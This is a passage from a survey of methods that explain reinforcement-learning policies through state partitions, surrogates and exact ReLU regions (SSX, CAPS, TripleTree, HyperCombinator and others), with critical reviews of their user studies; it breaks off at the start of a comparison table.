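On LunarLander, a reader can understand the rules in physical terms. One path in the PPO teacher's tree fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. On MsPacman, nobody knows what the features mean. One path chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The researchers had a language model put such paths into prose, but its explanation only lists which features were above or below their thresholds. They acknowledge that the features lack meaning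 and hope to replace them with ones that people can name.

The Shapley values and the surrogates can also seem to conflict. By Shapley value, vertical velocity is the most influential feature for all three LunarLander teachers, but its weight in the linear regression for the DQN teacher is only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for height. This may be because the regression treats the actions as numbers. If a faster fall makes the teacher fire the main engine (2) where it would otherwise have fired the left (1) or right (3) engine, the average action number hardly changes.

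### When fidelity and return disagree

The clearest case is the DQN teacher for LunarLander, where the tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression matched the teacher in fewer states, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of its return.

The performance difference identity (see the section on the critic-driven method) implies that a surrogate can earn a higher return than its teacher only if it sometimes chooses a better action. Logistic regression must therefore have chosen better actions in at least some of the 27% of cases where it differed from the teacher. The tree differed less often, but on balance its differences lowered the return.

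The percentages probably make the difference look larger than it is, because the researchers describe the DQN teacher as one of the weaker ones, and dividing by a small return produces large percentages. If the linear regression, at −1,471%, lost 500 points per episode, the teacher would have earned 34 points, the tree 15 and logistic regression 67, all far below the 200 that count as a solution. The surrogates would rank in the same order, but none of them would land well.

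Qian and colleagues had already found both kinds of mismatch between fidelity and performance in 2025. On *MsPacman*, the logistic regression for the PPO teacher matched 82.9% of the teacher's actions but played poorly. On *RoadRunner*, the tree for the DQN teacher matched only 54.7% but outperformed its teacher.

Because of such cases, ReShap uses return as its main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. This priority makes more sense for replacing the teacher policy than for explaining it, since the logistic regression that earns nearly twice the DQN teacher's return is the less accurate description of that teacher.

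### Fifty people and four questions

The ReShap study is one of the few in this field that had people use a surrogate. Fifty participants received a decision tree for *MsPacman* and the feature values of four states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

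The paper charts the answers, times and ratings, but its text gives no overall accuracy, average time, average rating or statistical test. Its conclusion that the method preserves comprehension and trust therefore has little support.

It is also doubtful that the participants saw a ReShap tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the published path through ReShap's tree for the PPO teacher tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds no higher than about 20. The questions do fit the 2025 tree by Qian and colleagues, which tests features 12, 4 and 2 with thresholds in the thousands. Qian and colleagues had fitted that tree to 36 border points and used it in a similar study of 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

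With that tree, the second question takes three comparisons. Feature 12 is 6,893, below the threshold of 14,173; feature 4 is 765, below 2,305; and feature 2 is 6,188, below 6,695, so the answer is action 7. A participant can answer correctly without knowing anything about the game, the meaning of the features or the teacher's strategy.

The researchers checked the answers against the tree's output, so correct answers would show that people can follow a small printed tree, not that they can predict the teacher. Even if the participants saw ReShap's own tree, it was a version cut to three levels for readability. The reported returns and fidelity are for the full tree, whose size the paper doesn't give.

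The study also does not compare the tree with another kind of explanation, or with no explanation. A similar lack of comparison makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. The study's plan includes pairs of video clips, one of the teacher playing and one of a surrogate, with a rating for each, but the paper describes only a single overall rating of the tree. A high rating is desirable only if the tree deserves it, and the researchers would have had to show people a bad tree as well to find out whether they can tell a good one from a bad one.

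## Clustering states by where the policy leads

SILVER groups states by the features behind the teacher's action, and most trees group them by the action itself. Another option is to group them by what happens next. In the three-formula Mountain Car run traced in the section on critic-driven partitioning, the car passes position −0.57 twice, first rolling left at about step 10 and then speeding right at about step 42. The two states are only about 0.05 apart in the original units, but they belong to different stages of the trip, so a reader who wants to know the teacher's plan needs them in separate groups.

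The idea of grouping states by where they lead comes from planning. *Bisimulation* groups states that have similar rewards and lead to similar places, as *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes. Other methods look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, and build multi-step actions around them. These methods help an agent plan or learn, while the methods in this section describe a teacher that has already finished learning.

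### Distance along the teacher's path

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Strategic State eXplanation, or SSX. It needs a teacher that answers queries and a simulator, but no critic. SSX treats two states as close if the teacher is likely to get from one to the other. Write f(s, s′) for the probability that the teacher's next state after s is s′. SSX draws an arrow from s to s′ with length

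−log f(s, s′)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. Suppose the teacher goes from A directly to B with probability 0.1 and to C with probability 0.9, and from C to B with probability 0.8. The direct arrow has length 2.30, while the path through C has length 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 and probability 0.72, so SSX uses the path through C.

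SSX also counts the paths that leave a group. For a group Φ and a state s, C(s, Φ) is the number of most likely paths that start in Φ, end outside it and pass through s. For example, suppose a building has 100 squares, and 25 of them form a room with a single exit square. Every path from the room's other 24 squares to the 75 squares outside the room passes through the exit, so the exit's count is 24 × 75 = 1,800.

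To form the groups, SSX gives each state coordinates computed from the graph, so that well-connected states lie close together. This technique is called spectral clustering. SSX then looks for the groups that minimise

Σ_Φ Σ_{s in Φ} [ ‖s − c_Φ‖² − η C(s, Φ) ]

where s stands for the state's coordinates and c_Φ for the centre of its group. The first term is the one that k-means minimises. The second favours placing a state in a group whose exits run through it, and η sets its weight. The search proceeds as in k-means.

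Luss and colleagues state that this procedure must converge because every round lowers the objective. That holds for k-means, where a state's contribution to the objective depends only on the centres. In SSX, moving one state also changes the path counts of others, so a round could raise the objective. The proof therefore has a gap, although the procedure gave usable groups in the experiments.

### Choosing the states to head for

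Within each group, SSX selects a few *strategic states*, which serve as intermediate goals. It looks for states g₁ to gₘ that maximise

Σᵢ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σ_{i<j} max( γ(gᵢ, gⱼ), γ(gⱼ, gᵢ) )

The first term favours exits. The second is meant to keep the chosen states apart. The paper calls γ the "value" of the most likely path between two states, which could mean the path's probability or its length. The second term works as intended only if γ is the probability. If γ were the length, the formula would favour states that are close together.

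Suppose a room has two doors with counts of 900 and 700, and the square in front of the first door has a count of 850. SSX picks the first door, then adds whichever state raises the total most. Let λ = 200, and let the path probabilities be 0.9 to the square and 0.01 to the second door. The square adds 850 − 180 = 670 and the second door adds 700 − 2 = 698, so SSX picks the second door. In the group that contains the final goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

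Finding the most likely path between every pair of states is impossible in a game with billions of possible boards. For such games, SSX includes only the states within N moves of the current one. With five possible actions and N = 8, there could be 390,625 of them. In a small version of Pac-Man, the number grew as if there were only two or three options per move, because Pac-Man and the ghost kept returning to earlier positions. That gives between 256 and about 6,600 states. (The text gives N = 8 for this game, but the table of settings gives 6.)

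This kind of explanation covers only the teacher's next few moves, and it depends somewhat on N. When Luss and colleagues varied N between 3 and 6, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state changed by 0.7 to 1.3 squares on average. That change is small for a 10-by-7 board, but more noticeable given that Pac-Man can move only three to six squares. Removing three random pieces of food from the starting board shifted the position by 0.6 squares.

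### Rooms, keys and ghosts

Four Rooms is an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls, with the goal in the upper right corner. SSX found four groups that match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal room, the first door SSX selected is the one that leads straight to the goal. The short explanation of the policy is that the agent goes to the door, preferably the one to the goal room.

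VIPER's tree groups the same squares by action, which produces scattered groups. In the lower left room, squares where the agent goes up are mixed in with squares where it goes right. Both moves often bring the agent equally close to the door, so the teacher's choice between them can be arbitrary. A tree that copies actions has to reproduce these choices, but SSX can ignore them because both routes lead to the same door.

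SSX received no map of the walls, but the researchers set the number of groups to four. They describe this choice as generally depending on what people can understand. The result shows that SSX can recover the rooms when given the right number of groups.

In Door-Key, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal, and sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. Luss and colleagues trained one teacher with a locked door and another with an unlocked one. The strategic states make the difference between the teachers easy to see. In the first teacher's, the agent faces the key and then picks it up, while in the second's, it faces the door and then passes through it.

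The Pac-Man game has one ghost and one pill. The EAT teacher earned rewards for eating food, and the HUNT teacher for eating the ghost, which Pac-Man can do only after eating the pill. In EAT's strategic states, Pac-Man has eaten nearby food or is avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill. In HUNT's strategic states, Pac-Man is approaching the ghost after eating the pill, or waiting at a distance while the ghost is near the pill.

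### Telling a hunter from an eater

Luss and colleagues used these two teachers in a user study. Each participant answered 20 questions, ten with SSX explanations and ten with VIPER explanations. In each set, half the explanations described EAT and half described HUNT. Participants said which teacher each explanation described or answered "unclear". SSX explanations were rows of game boards with the strategic state highlighted. For VIPER, the researchers turned five rules into pictures that marked the possible positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill. Everyone first saw a worked example of each type.

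After removing five probable repeat submissions, the researchers had 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, not necessarily in AI. Participants identified the teacher significantly more accurately with SSX than with VIPER (p = 0.01 in a paired test). They judged under 5% of the SSX explanations unclear, compared with over 25% of the VIPER ones (320 answers per method). They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

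Part of the advantage may come from the pictures. SSX shows whole boards, including which food Pac-Man has already eaten, and these can reveal the goal even if the grouping adds nothing. A third set of questions, with boards chosen at random from each teacher's games, would have separated the effect of the pictures from that of the grouping. Luss and colleagues tried picking the boards with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. They found that these boards made poor intermediate goals, but did not show them to the participants.

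The study tests whether people can recognise which of two general aims a teacher has, but not whether they can predict its next action. Someone who correctly identifies a hunter may still not know whether it will turn left at the next corner.

The study also does not cover continuous control, and Luss and colleagues leave continuous states to future work. That extension would be difficult because a walking robot, for example, hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. Researchers therefore can't estimate transition probabilities by counting until they have divided the state space into regions.

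### Abstracted Policy Graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents a teacher as a graph whose nodes are groups of states. Each node has one action, and each arrow gives the probability that this action leads to another group. The method handles deterministic teachers and yes-or-no features. It needs the teacher's actions, recorded transitions and the value function V, but not Q.

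The method first sorts states by the teacher's action. It then splits each group on the feature that matters most for V. The importance of a feature within a group is

(q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states with and without a "no" for that feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. Splitting continues until every importance, ignoring its sign, is at or below a threshold.

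Topin and Veloso tested this on an invented production task. In their small example, the agent has to make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4. Making item 3 uses up item 4, and making item 4 requires no other items. Item 2 is not needed. The agent loses one point for every step except the last.

| Items 3 and 4 in stock | Teacher's action | V |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | make 4 | −3 |
| Only 4 | make 3 | −2 |
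| Only 3 | make 4 | −1 |
| Both | make 1 | 0 |

Sorting by action puts the first and third rows in one group. If the states are equally common, item 3 has an importance of 2 × ½ = 1 in this group and item 2 has 0. Splitting the group on item 3 gives four groups in total, which form a simple chain: make 4, make 3, make 4 again, make 1. Separating the two occasions for making item 4 would not help an ordinary tree copy actions, because the action is the same both times.

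However, the experiments used a threshold of 1, and the method splits a group only if the importance exceeds the threshold, so the two occasions would stay together. Topin and Veloso justify the threshold by treating importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches. In this example that change is 2, but the importance is at most half of that because the square root never exceeds ½.

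The unsplit group can also lead to errors in the graph. Half of the group's states lead to "make 3" and half to "make 1". Because the graph is a Markov chain, its probabilities depend only on the current group. It therefore allows an agent with no items to make item 4 and then go straight to item 1, which is impossible.

In larger tests with 15 items and 32,768 states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time with transitions from only 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with transitions from 80%. It predicted later actions reliably when the task had no randomness, but when the task had some, its accuracy fell the further ahead it predicted.

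The graphs also stayed small. As the number of items rose from 5 to 30, the number of states grew from 32 to 1,073,741,824, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso suggest that the size depends mainly on how many actions the task takes. Their generated tasks took about twice as many steps as there were items, so this result may not hold for a task where many combinations of features matter. With F features, the splitting could give each action up to 2^F groups. Their user study was still under way.

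### CAPS: nodes with descriptions

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) adapts policy graphs to continuous features and to teachers that choose actions probabilistically, and labels the nodes in plain English. It starts from fewer than 500 recorded steps, with the teacher's action and V at each step.

CAPS groups the steps with CLTree, an algorithm that mixes artificial points evenly into the data and trains a decision tree to tell real from artificial. Areas dense with real points become groups. Cutting the tree off higher up gives fewer, larger groups. CAPS chooses the cutoff height that minimises the sum of the average disagreement among actions within a group, a value error, and a penalty for each additional group.

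The value error compares a group's mean V with the discounted mean V of the groups it leads to. The published formula leaves out the reward for the step between them. In the version of Mountain Car where each step has a reward of -1, even a perfect graph would therefore have an error of 1 in every group.

To label the groups, a user supplies simple statements that a program can check, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left quickly". CAPS combines the statements that are true of enough states in a group. It does this after clustering, so a poor choice of statements makes the labels worse but doesn't change the groups. A later method by Domenech i Vila and colleagues, described by Saulières, instead starts with such statements and builds each node from a formula over them.

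In the Mountain Car graph, the car starts at the bottom and varies its action. Once it is high on the left slope, it usually stops accelerating and rolls down. CAPS marks this node as critical because the teacher's choice of action there is among its least random, but a different action would not necessarily reduce the return by much.

On most of five tasks, CAPS was about as faithful to the teacher as two other kinds of policy graph, one by Topin and Veloso and an older one by Zahavy and colleagues that groups states by hand-designed features. On a simple grid task, Topin and Veloso's graph matched the teacher more often than CAPS did.

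### Finding the car on the graph

McCalmon and colleagues compared the three kinds of graph in a user study with paid online workers. Each worker saw a picture of the car and had to find the matching node. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked which action the agent would probably take. A fourth group answered only the question about the action, without a graph.

| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
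|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstracted Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy's graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's summary, people were right 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best graph, but those figures come from the 20 slowest responses for each graph. Over all responses, the figures are 70% and 16%, still a large difference. The 2022 paper reports 120 workers, but the responses add up to 163, the number given in an extended version, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*.

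Only the CAPS graph had descriptions in words, so the study cannot show whether the CAPS groups are better. Finding the car on the left slope is much easier if a node is labelled "on the left slope". To test the clustering, the researchers would have needed similar labels on the other graphs. The result does support labelling nodes, which could also be done for Voronoi cells or the leaves of a tree.

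The workers without a graph did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three actions. The researchers had chosen a task in which the agent behaves counterintuitively, and they had picked three pictures from a single episode. A graph probably helps less when the agent does what people expect.

The extended version added "what if" questions, which let users make the agent take a different action in a critical state and see how many steps it would then need and how likely it was to fail. In a study with no comparison group, about 50 students rated their confidence in understanding the agent before and after asking up to three such questions. The abstract reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of users. In the published tables, it rose for 48% and fell for 18% on Mountain Car, and rose for 29% and fell for 20% on a grid task.

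### One tree for action, value and movement

*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) uses an ordinary decision tree but chooses splits to make each leaf uniform in the policy's action, the value of the state and the change in state from one step to the next. The method needs only recorded states, actions and rewards. It doesn't need a critic because it calculates each state's value as the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it in the recording.

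In the continuous version of Mountain Car, a car crossing the valley floor 28 steps before the goal and a car five steps from the goal may both push right. An action-only tree can put these two states in the same leaf. With γ = 0.99, the first state is worth at most 76 and the second at most 96, and TripleTree can use this difference in value to separate them.

Three weights determine how much each kind of uniformity counts. Suppose one possible first split removes 50% of the variation in action, 10% of the variation in value and 30% of the variation in movement. Another removes 10%, 60% and 20%. With equal weights, both score 0.30. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first scores 0.22 and the second 0.42, so the tree uses the second.

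Bewley and Lawry first tested this on a simulated road with a wall at each end, where a vehicle earns reward for speed. Trees that weighted action, value and movement equally eventually predicted action and movement almost as well as trees grown to predict only one of the three. They predicted value noticeably less well, so the researchers gave value 60% of the weight in the plots.

One plot shows an isolated area in which the vehicle accelerates towards a wall. Bewley and Lawry explain that the crash is already unavoidable there, so accelerating at least earns the reward for speed before the crash. The action looks like a mistake when viewed alone.

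Each leaf also stores the probability of moving to each other leaf and the average time this takes. A shortest-path search like the one in SSX then finds the most likely sequence of leaves between two situations. Bewley and Lawry draw a path through these leaves that follows the average direction of movement in each. Such a path may never have occurred in the recordings. It is useful for exploring the teacher's behaviour, but it can also join parts of different episodes that no single episode could combine, as in the production example.

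On the continuous version of LunarLander, they grew a tree from 100,000 recorded steps and selected the version with 450 leaves. That is too many to read, so they plotted averages over two features at a time. The plots showed that the teacher lands better from the left than from the right, although the task is symmetric. From the right, it takes a wider curve and sometimes misses the pad, so it has to shuffle along the ground. It also straightens up directly from a leftward tilt but tends to overshoot from a rightward one.

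This is a weakness in a high-scoring teacher, and a developer could act on it. Anyone who suspected it could check the difference in landings by comparing two averages from the recordings. The tree is useful because it gave the researchers a reason to look. They did not test whether other people would notice the same thing.

### Stages with a controller

SSX produces a sequence of stages but no controller, because a strategic state shows where the teacher is heading but not which action leads there. The other methods attach actions to their groups, so someone could in principle run them, but none of the papers reports the return this would give. If the teacher pushes left half the time and right the other half in a CAPS node, an agent that chose randomly in those proportions might never build up speed.

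Sub-policies have the opposite limitation. Deproost and colleagues' three-formula surrogate for Mountain Car can drive the car, but its table does not give the order of the stages, so a reader has to simulate the run to find it. Counting how often one region follows another in the recordings would add this information to any partition with almost no extra computation.

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) come closest to combining stages with sub-policies in continuous control. Their teacher was a TD3 network for HalfCheetah with an average return of about 9,668. They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps, compressed each state's 17 features to two coordinates and clustered the resulting points.

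The clustering groups similar states, and the transitions determine only the number of clusters. For each number from 2 to 20, the researchers computed the entropy of the next cluster given the current one, which is low if the next cluster is easy to predict. They chose ten clusters, which gave the lowest average entropy. Cluster 7, for example, leads to cluster 8 in 250 of 251 cases, so its entropy is 0.03. Cluster 5 leads to cluster 0 in 276 cases and cluster 6 in 244, and its entropy is 0.87.

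The clusters correspond to recognisable phases of running. From the air, the robot lands on its front leg, pulls in its rear leg, leans back and takes off again. It then either repeats this cycle or, if it leans back further, goes through four more phases in which it lands on its rear leg or both legs and jumps again. The researchers think the longer cycle occurs when the robot fails to return directly to the first phase.

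For each phase, they fitted a model that adds up one curve per feature, which is more flexible than a linear formula but can still be plotted. These models explained 61% to 90% of the variation in the teacher's actions. The fit was worst when the front leg hit the ground, where forces change abruptly.

Yasui and colleagues also fitted separate models to the two branches after phase 5. The speed at which the body tips forwards or backwards influenced the actions more strongly when the robot went on to the longer cycle. They conclude that the policy uses this speed to choose the branch, but the comparison shows only that the two groups of states differ. To test the conclusion, they would have to change the tipping speed in the simulator and see whether the robot switches to the other cycle.

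The phase models also lack a readable rule for deciding which phase a new state belongs to. A program has to compress the state to the same two coordinates, and a person cannot express the result as a condition on the robot's joints. Yasui and colleagues did not use the ten models to control the robot, so it is unknown whether the robot would keep running.

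## What access to the network or its training adds

The methods described so far build regions from the teacher's behavior, but many teachers already divide the state space into exact regions. Policy networks are commonly built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units is exactly linear within each of many regions, so anyone who has the weights can calculate each region's formula instead of fitting it.

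### Two hidden units and one input

An invented network for Mountain Car takes only the velocity v and has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 50v + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 50v − 1)

F = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The first unit switches on at v = −0.02 and the second at v = 0.02, which gives three regions:

| Velocity | h₁ | h₂ | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to −0.02 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 50v + 1 | 0 | 50v |
| above 0.02 | 50v + 1 | 50v − 1 | 1 |

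Two units could have four on-off patterns, but only three occur because the second unit can't be on while the first is off. The formulas for neighboring regions agree at their shared border, so the force never jumps there, whereas in most surrogates it does.

The same calculation works for larger networks. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and an output layer W₃. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. As long as no unit switches, the weights of the network's formula are

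W = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

and the offset follows in the same way. To explain one action, an analyst runs the network once, notes which units are on and multiplies the matrices. LIME estimates a local formula from samples, whereas this one is exact, and the conditions that keep each unit on or off show precisely where it applies. (Many policies squeeze their output into the permitted range at the end, in which case the formula is exact up to that last step.)

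If the network is small enough, its regions are a complete explanation. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) trained a policy with a single hidden unit on the continuous version of Mountain Car and rewrote it as one if-then-else rule with a linear formula in each branch. The rule's average return was 92.8. Because velocity dominates the rule, they simplified it to "accelerate left if the car is moving left, otherwise accelerate right", and the return fell only to 92.2.

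### How many regions a trained policy has

A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, but many of them never occur. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting exactly how many do is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm is known.

Counting the regions that a policy passes through is easier. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units, on four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They connected the successive states of an episode with straight lines and calculated every point where a unit switches on or off. Training appeared to do little to pack small regions into the parts of the state space that the policy visits most. The number of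 borders along the finished policy's path rose by only about 50% during training, and the paths of an agent acting at random crossed borders at a similar density.

The density of borders along a path was roughly proportional to the number of units. A network with 192 units therefore has about six times as many borders along a given path as one with 32, even if both run equally well. The count reflects the size of the network more than the complexity of its behaviour. Cohan and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the trained HalfCheetah policies. The copies were tuned to earn similar returns, yet they crossed far fewer borders. Different starting weights may explain part of this difference, but it suggests that readers don't need to know about many of the original networks' borders.

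Wabartha and Pineau counted linear formulas instead of borders. Their network had two layers of 1,024 units and controlled the robot in Cheetah run, a task similar to HalfCheetah. Although running is repetitive, the network used about 950 different formulas in an episode of 1,000 steps. With 17 features and six motors, those formulas contain about 100,000 numbers, so the exact explanation is longer than a recording of the episode's states and actions, which contains 23,000.

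### Exact answers for one state, and proofs

An analyst can still use the region around a single state. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose this for policies with discrete actions. To answer "why this action?", they list the inequalities that define the state's region, add the condition that the chosen action scores highest, and remove every inequality that the others already imply. To answer "why not that action?", they switch units on or off, first one at a time and then in larger groups, until they reach a region where the other action scores highest. The answer is the set of inequalities that changed. In the small network above, similar reasoning shows that a car with a velocity of 0.01 doesn't get full throttle to the right because its velocity is at most 0.02.

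In a real network, each inequality can involve every feature, and the list can grow with the number of units. Woods and colleagues concede that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" and have not tested them on users. Their search also measures distance by the number of units that switch. A region one switch away can be further from the current state than a region several switches away, so the search may not find the smallest change to the state that would alter the action.

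Exact regions are more useful for proofs. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, converted networks into trees that choose the same action in every state. Each conversion took less than a minute. Checking whether the controller meets its goal was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. A proof about the tree also holds for the network, which is not guaranteed with VIPER's trees because they only approximate the network.

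The method suits tasks with few features. For a network with two hidden layers of equal width, Chang and colleagues' upper limit on the size of the tree grows with the fourth power of the width on Mountain Car, which has two features, and the eighth power on CartPole, which has four. For a robot with 24 features, the limit would grow with the 48th power.

### Merging regions without seeing them

A black-box method has no access to the exact borders, so in effect it merges many of the network's regions into one, which introduces some error. The error is often small because neighbouring formulas tend to be similar. For example, if a network approximates the curve s² between −1 and 1 with 1,000 short lines, a surrogate with ten equal regions has a typical error of only 0.003.

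Merging regions causes larger errors where the network's output changes quickly. If a surrogate of the small velocity network uses −1 for negative velocities and 1 for the rest, it is right in the two outer regions but wrong by up to 1 in the middle. An analyst with the weights can calculate this maximum, because the difference between two linear formulas is always largest at a corner of the region they share. Recordings show the error only in the states they contain. If the network also braked in a band of velocities 0.001 wide, a car whose velocity changes by up to 0.004 per step could jump over the band in every recorded episode, and no black-box method could then discover the band from the recordings.

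### Prototypes from real states

Another option is to train a policy that consists of a few simple pieces from the start. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, give the policy a fixed number of cluster centres, each with one action aᵢ and a weight cᵢ. In state s, the average action is

Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ), where wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²)

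Here sᵢ is a centre and τ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. If two centres recommend actions 1 and −1 with weights w = 4 and w = 0.5, the resulting action is 3.5/5.5 ≈ 0.64. The extra 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of 0. This default dominates when the state is far from every centre, which also indicates that the state is unfamiliar. Because the clusters overlap, the method blends actions rather than strictly partitioning the state space.

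Every centre must be a state that the agent has actually visited. Gradient descent can't choose among these states, so the algorithm adjusts the actions and weights, then tries random swaps of centres, and repeats. It favours spread-out centres, so that most states are close to only one. A neural network still estimates the values during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks against neural policies trained with either PPO or a related algorithm, TRPO. With the largest number of clusters (20 on the three easier tasks and 40 on the four robot tasks), it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, 5 or 10, it lost to both on all seven. Ten clusters were enough for a four-legged robot to walk, with 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 in the neural policy. On a two-legged walker, even 40 clusters only kept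 the robot upright.

The policies for a hopping robot and a version of HalfCheetah had ten clusters each, but the hopper relied on only three and HalfCheetah on four. In the hopper, one cluster pushes off, one rotates the ankle in the air and one handles the landing. Policies limited to so few clusters from the start never learned to walk, so the researchers had to pick out the important clusters by hand after training.

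They also tried letting gradient descent move the centres freely. With extra encouragement to explore, one of the two standard algorithms then outperformed their method on each of the four robots. But some centres became impossible postures, with the robot's legs passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate the clusters to the gait. The critic-driven Voronoi method has some of the same risk because its codewords are averages of states.

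### Eight formulas and a hidden switch

Each sub-policy in Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator is a linear formula instead of a fixed action. In each state, a gating network scores the sub-policies, and the one with the highest score computes the action alone. This hard choice blocks gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the choice. The algorithm therefore uses a smooth approximation of the choice when it calculates gradients. It also rewards the gate for using all the sub-policies, because the gate may otherwise end up using only one.

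The researchers tested versions with 8 and 64 formulas as sub-policies on 23 control tasks and compared them with the usual neural policy trained by the same algorithm, SAC. The average score over the middle half of the runs was 0.81 with eight formulas, 0.85 with 64 and 0.87 for the neural policy, out of a maximum of 1. The version with eight formulas came within 3% of the neural policy, or beat it, on 57% of the tasks. It learned Cheetah run faster at first, but the neural policy overtook it after about a million steps.

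The action can jump at the borders between regions, but this did little harm when the researchers replaced the robot's actions with random ones for 100 steps. The HyperCombinator lost no more return overall than the neural policy.

In a maze, a four-legged robot with eight sub-policies used two of them to walk straight and two to turn, so a reader can follow its route as a sequence of stages. Hard mazes required more sub-policies, and only the version with 64 performed well in all four mazes. That version needed more training than the neural policy.

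Each of the eight sub-policies can apply in many separate parts of the state space, so the regions may not be simple. The gate that sets their borders has three layers of 1,024 units and more than two million weights, about 30 times as many as the pole-balancing network from the first section. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the gate is not interpretable. A reader can see exactly which formula produced an action but not why the gate selected it. An analyst could fit a decision tree to the gate's choices, but would then have to check how closely the tree matches them.

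### Explaining afterwards or training a readable policy

Akrour and colleagues argue for training the readable policy directly instead of having it imitate a teacher. They point out that imitation errors can compound, and that a simple policy may need a different strategy from its teacher's. For example, a robot with a small policy might do best by crawling, which it can't learn from a teacher that runs.

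An experiment by Wabartha and Pineau seems to support this. They trained student networks with 32 hidden units to imitate a strong teacher on Cheetah run, where the neural policies score around 800. The students scored roughly 120 at best, even when they were also trained on states they had reached themselves. Yet networks with only four hidden units scored about 400 when they learned the task directly. The students may have done poorly partly because their training data came from the teacher's whole learning history. Wabartha and Pineau also didn't try to distil the teacher into eight linear sub-policies.

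Orfanos and Lelis offer a broader comparison. They distilled teachers into trees at most six tests deep with VIPER, once with constant leaves and once with linear ones. They also trained networks with six hidden units directly, each equivalent to a tree of the same depth, and larger networks with 32. These are the returns on six of their eight tasks:

| Task | Distilled, constant leaves | Distilled, linear leaves | Trained directly, 6 units | Trained directly, 32 units | Patterns used with 32 units |
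|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 771 | 4,600 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,505 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| BipedalWalker | 193 | 301 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 362 | 366 | 271 | 190 |

The last column gives the approximate number of on-off patterns, each with its own formula, that occurred in 100 episodes.

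Direct training with six units clearly beat distillation into linear leaves on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Orfanos and Lelis also report a large advantage on Walker2d, but the gap of about 200 points is smaller than the spread between runs. On BipedalWalker, the distilled tree did as well as direct training, and its one-feature tests are easier to read than the weighted sums in the directly trained policies. The researchers did not evaluate how well people understand either kind of policy.

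A policy trained directly as a set of regional pieces needs no surrogate, so there is no fidelity to check. The same is true of a distilled tree that replaces its teacher as the controller. Both approaches require an owner who can change the controller, and direct training also requires access to the environment and its reward.

Neither approach can explain a controller that has to stay in use or has already caused an accident. A readable policy trained on the same task would be a new policy, and it might act differently from the controller even if it earned the same return. An investigator who has the controller's weights can calculate the exact formula that produced the action under investigation. Without the weights, the investigator has to rely on a surrogate and measure how closely it matches the controller.

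## How the methods compare

The methods differ in what an analyst needs to use them and in what a reader gets. The last column of this table includes only evidence from people.

| Method | Access needed | Borders | Inside a region | Actions | Largest task tested | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
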